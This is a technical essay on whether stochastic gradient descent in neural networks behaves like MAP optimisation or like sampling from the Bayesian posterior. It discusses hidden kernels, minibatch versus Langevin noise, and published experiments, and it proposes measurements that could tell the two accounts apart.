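The study is good evidence that trained kernels move towards the labels, which the infinite-width kernel cannot do. But it doesn't show whether SGD behaves like MAP optimisation or like sampling, because MAP kernels move towards the labels at any width, and so do the kernels of posterior samples if the width is comparable to D or the data set is large relative to the width. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, far more than the number of channels in an ordinary ResNet layer.

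The measures also do not depend on the kernel's overall scale, where the two accounts differ most. Multiplying a kernel by a constant changes neither its correlations nor its share of variance along the class directions, and in the marginal likelihood the fitted weights absorb the constant.

The flat intermediate spectra may count against the MAP account, because in a linear network with ten outputs, every hidden kernel of the MAP estimate has at most ten nonzero eigenvalues. But a ResNet is nonlinear and has connections that carry earlier activations forward, so I consider this weak evidence.

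### Minibatch noise and Langevin noise

Aitchison warns that MAP inference may approximate SGD's kernels very poorly and suggests Langevin sampling as a starting point for thinking about SGD's noise. Bauer and colleagues call Langevin training a "naive approximation" of SGD because it replaces minibatch fluctuations with uncorrelated noise.

Let C(θ) be the covariance of the gradients of individual examples. For minibatches of b examples drawn without replacement, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* gives the covariance of the gradient noise as

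((n − b)/(nb)) C(θ)

With learning rate η and a small minibatch of size b, each SGD step adds noise of covariance η²C(θ)/b. Langevin sampling at the same learning rate adds noise of variance 2η/n to every weight.

The ratio of the two is an effective temperature, equal to ηnc/(2b) along a direction in which the gradient variance is c. With η = 0.1, b = 100 and n = 50,000, this is 25 for c = 1 but 0.0025 for c = 0.0001, so the same run is too hot in some directions and too cold in others. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) cites measurements by Fioresi and colleagues in which each layer had its own temperature, and these temperatures did not simply follow η/b.

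Most directions receive no minibatch noise. C(θ) is an average over n examples, so its rank is at most n. With ten million weights and 50,000 training examples, the noise at any point covers at most 0.5% of the directions. The same paper also cites Chaudhari and Soatto, who write SGD's long-run distribution as e^(−Φ/T) and show that Φ equals the training loss only if the noise has the same variance in every direction.

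Minibatch noise also depends on the weights. It stops if the network fits every example exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero, whereas Langevin noise continues. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) derives a long-run distribution with power-law tails even for linear regression with a single weight, where the posterior would be Gaussian.

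#### Minibatch noise can lower the hidden kernel

Ziyin and colleagues study losses that stay the same when one multiplies one group of weights by a constant and divides another by it. Linear and ReLU networks have this property. The difference between the squared norms of the two groups then behaves in three ways:

- Gradient descent with very small steps and no weight decay preserves it.
- Under SGD, it typically moves towards a value at which the gradient noise in the two groups balances.
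- Under Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction, with no prior to contain the weights, it spreads without limit.

The one-example network shows what this means for the kernel. Give it many copies of its example, with targets scattered around 2 with a standard deviation of 1. Work in whitened coordinates, with u_i = √N v_i, and let r be the average error of a minibatch. One SGD step on half the squared error is

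w_i ← w_i − ηr u_i/√N

u_i ← u_i − ηr w_i/√N

Each step therefore multiplies w_i² − u_i² by 1 − η²r²/N. The difference shrinks in every unit until w_i and u_i are equal. An output of 2 then requires K_1 = 2/√N, which is the MAP value under the width-scaled prior, even though the loss contains no penalty.

With N = 1000, η = 0.1 and one example per step, the K_1 of a network initialized from a prior draw falls to about 0.35 after 100,000 steps and 0.08 after 300,000, then settles near 0.063. Langevin sampling would have kept K_1 near 1, so the two kinds of noise move the kernel in opposite directions here.

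The effect is slow in wide networks because its rate falls as 1/N at a fixed learning rate. It is also less exact in nonlinear networks. When Ziyin and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 200 hidden units, the norms of its two layers became only approximately equal.

### The case for SGD as an approximate sampler

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, keep the learning rate constant, so that SGD bounces around a minimum instead of settling. They assume that the gradient noise is Gaussian with a constant covariance C, that the steps are small, and that the loss is quadratic with Hessian A. The long-run distribution is then Gaussian, and its covariance Σ satisfies

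ΣA + AΣ = (η/b) C

The posterior covariance is A⁻¹/n. Mandt and colleagues choose the learning rate that brings the two distributions as close as possible in Kullback–Leibler divergence:

η = 2bd / (n Tr C)

where d is the number of weights. This sets the average effective temperature to 1. Multiplying the gradient by (2b/n) C⁻¹ instead gives the exact posterior under their assumptions. In linear regression on wine quality data, the measured covariance of the SGD iterates closely matched the predicted one.

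A correct average temperature can still leave most directions wrong. If the model is correct and the weights are near the optimum, C is approximately equal to A for a log likelihood loss. The equation then gives SGD a variance of η/(2b) in every direction, however flat or steep the loss is. With η = 0.1, b = 100 and n = 50,000:

| Curvature | Posterior variance | SGD variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |
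| 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.0005 |

Along directions that do not affect the training outputs, SGD adds no noise, while the posterior keeps the full variance of the prior. A wide network has many such directions, and they contain much of the volume that separates posterior draws from the MAP estimate. They also leave C without an inverse, so the exact correction is unavailable. Mandt and colleagues assume that C has full rank and suggest adding weak Gaussian noise when it does not. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, object that the minima of neural networks are not quadratic.

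#### Comparing functions instead of weights

SGD could still find each function with roughly its posterior probability. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that this would help generalisation, because a posterior draw falls near a given minimum with probability proportional to the evidence for that minimum, which depends partly on the minimum's volume.

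Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the idea by having networks classify images of handwritten digits as odd or even. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 images a million times, each time from different initial weights. They defined a trained network's function as the labels it gave to 100 test images. To estimate the posterior, they drew a million functions from the NNGP.

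The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the NNGP. Functions that both procedures found accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. Their probabilities under the two procedures were typically within a factor of ten of each other, which is close given the 2^100 possible labellings.

These SGD runs gave different labels, so they did not all reach the same MAP function. But the differences may come from the initial weights rather than the minibatch noise. Mingard and colleagues also simulated noiseless gradient descent in an infinitely wide network from random initial weights. Its average error was 1.69%, and 65.8% of the SGD runs reached a function that it also found.

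The comparison has other limits. The NNGP's kernel does not adapt to the data, so the NNGP would poorly approximate the posterior of a finite network whose kernel does. Comparing only labels also ignores the size of the outputs.

### Random sampling against gradient training

Guess and check samples the posterior more directly, by drawing weights from the prior until a draw fits the training data. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) compared this method with SGD on binary classification with up to 32 training examples. SGD generalised better, and widening the network helped SGD but not guess and check.

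Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved a similar result for networks that have to recover a low-rank matrix from a few linear measurements. As the width grows, guess and check ends up generalising no better than a random draw from the prior. The theorem covers linear networks and activations such as tanh. Gradient descent from small initial weights generalised well at every width they tested, as the low-rank preference of the MAP estimate would suggest, so in this task training looks more like MAP optimisation than sampling. Increasing depth, by contrast, improved guess and check in linear networks with a normalised Gaussian prior.

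In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) found that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 300 to 600 images. They estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy in convolutional networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1. The shrinking advantage may explain why an earlier study with larger data sets found that typical networks that fit the training data generalise about as well as those trained with SGD.

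These results don't show how close SGD is to a MAP estimate, because a uniform prior over weights of 1 and −1 gives every setting the same prior probability. Similar accuracy is also weak evidence of similar distributions, since any two networks that fit the data tend to disagree less when the data set is large.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker place SGD between optimisation and sampling. They argue that late in training, SGD locally samples a tempered posterior that favours the weights it can easily reach. In their experiments, the weights' distance from their starting point eventually grew more slowly than the square root of time, the rate for free Brownian motion. A Langevin chain also slows down once the posterior confines it, so the slowing alone does not settle whether SGD behaves like one.

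*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes that SGD at a fixed learning rate minimises a free energy U − TS, where U is the training loss averaged over the weights that SGD visits, S is the entropy of those weights, and the temperature T rises with the learning rate. If U were instead the average of the negative log posterior divided by the number of training examples n, and T were 1/n, the distribution with the lowest free energy would be the posterior. At T = 0, minimising the free energy would give the MAP estimate. But the paper's test compares only the distributions that SGD reaches at different learning rates, so all of them may differ in shape from the distribution that minimises the free energy.

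### Training that reaches no mode

All of these accounts assume that training runs long enough. Mandt and colleagues note that their assumptions are often violated while SGD is still moving toward a minimum, and early stopping may end training during that phase. Some losses also have no finite minimum. Once a ReLU network classifies every training example correctly, its cross-entropy without weight decay keeps falling as the weights grow, so the stopping time determines their size.

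Even with weight decay, the initial weights can persist for a long time. If a weight has no effect on the training outputs, each SGD step with learning rate η and decay setting w multiplies it by 1 − ηw. Training on 50,000 examples for 200 epochs with minibatches of 128 takes about 78,000 steps. With w = 0.0005 and a constant learning rate of 0.1, about 2% of the initial weight remains. With a learning rate of 0.01, 68% remains. Both runs have the same objective, but only the first comes close to a mode.

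Whether early stopping resembles MAP optimisation depends on the scale of the initial weights. In a linear model that starts at zero, t steps of gradient descent with learning rate η cover a fraction 1 − e^(−aηt) of the distance to the best fit along a direction of curvature a. With a penalty that adds curvature λ, the optimum lies a fraction a/(a + λ) of the way from zero to the best fit. The two fractions are similar when λ = 1/(ηt), for example 63% and 50% when a = λ, so stopping early is roughly like using a tighter prior. If the initial weights are as large as typical prior draws, those that the data don't determine keep much of that size, and the network resembles a posterior draw even though training did not sample from the posterior.

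Training can also get stuck in a poor local minimum, as Lavie and colleagues note for noiseless gradient flow.

### Measurements that separate the accounts

Initial weights that persist through training can resemble a posterior draw, so the table gives them a separate column. The table assumes a wide network with the width-scaled prior and penalty, and the kernel comparison assumes one hidden layer.

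| Measurement | MAP estimate | Posterior draw | Weights still set by initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of weights on inputs that are always zero, relative to the prior | 0 | 1 | Initial ratio × (1 − ηw)^(2t) |
| Product of the squared-norm ratios ρ_ℓ | Far below 1 | Close to 1 | Depends on the initial scale |
| Hidden kernel relative to the prior kernel, from width N to 4N | Halves | Moves towards 1 | Depends on the initial scale |
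| w_i² − u_i² in each unit of the one-example network | 0 | Varies with a standard deviation of 2, unrelated to its initial value | Close to its initial value |
| Effect of doubling the initial weights | None | None | Changes the other measurements |

The easiest weights to interpret are those on unused inputs, such as the first-layer weights on always-black edge pixels in a fully connected digit classifier. Convolutional networks usually have no such weights because they share weights across positions.

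The result also depends on the optimiser. When the decay is added to the gradient, Adam divides each update by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so a first-layer weight of 0.04 on an unused pixel reaches zero in roughly 40 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. At the same learning rate, AdamW with weight decay w = 0.01 multiplies that weight by 0.99999 per step. On this measurement, the network trained with Adam would look like a MAP estimate, while the one trained with AdamW would look like its initialisation after a short run.

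The comparisons with the prior also require a specific prior. In Langevin training, the temperature and weight decay together determine the prior. SGD has no single temperature, so one has to choose the prior first and set the weight decay to match it.

Aitchison's ResNet experiment would be more informative if it recorded the kernels with their scale and repeated the training at two widths and two initial scales. If the ratio of the trained kernel to the prior kernel fell as width increased but did not depend on the initial scale, that would favour the MAP account. If the ratio changed with the initial scale, training would have reached neither a mode nor the posterior.
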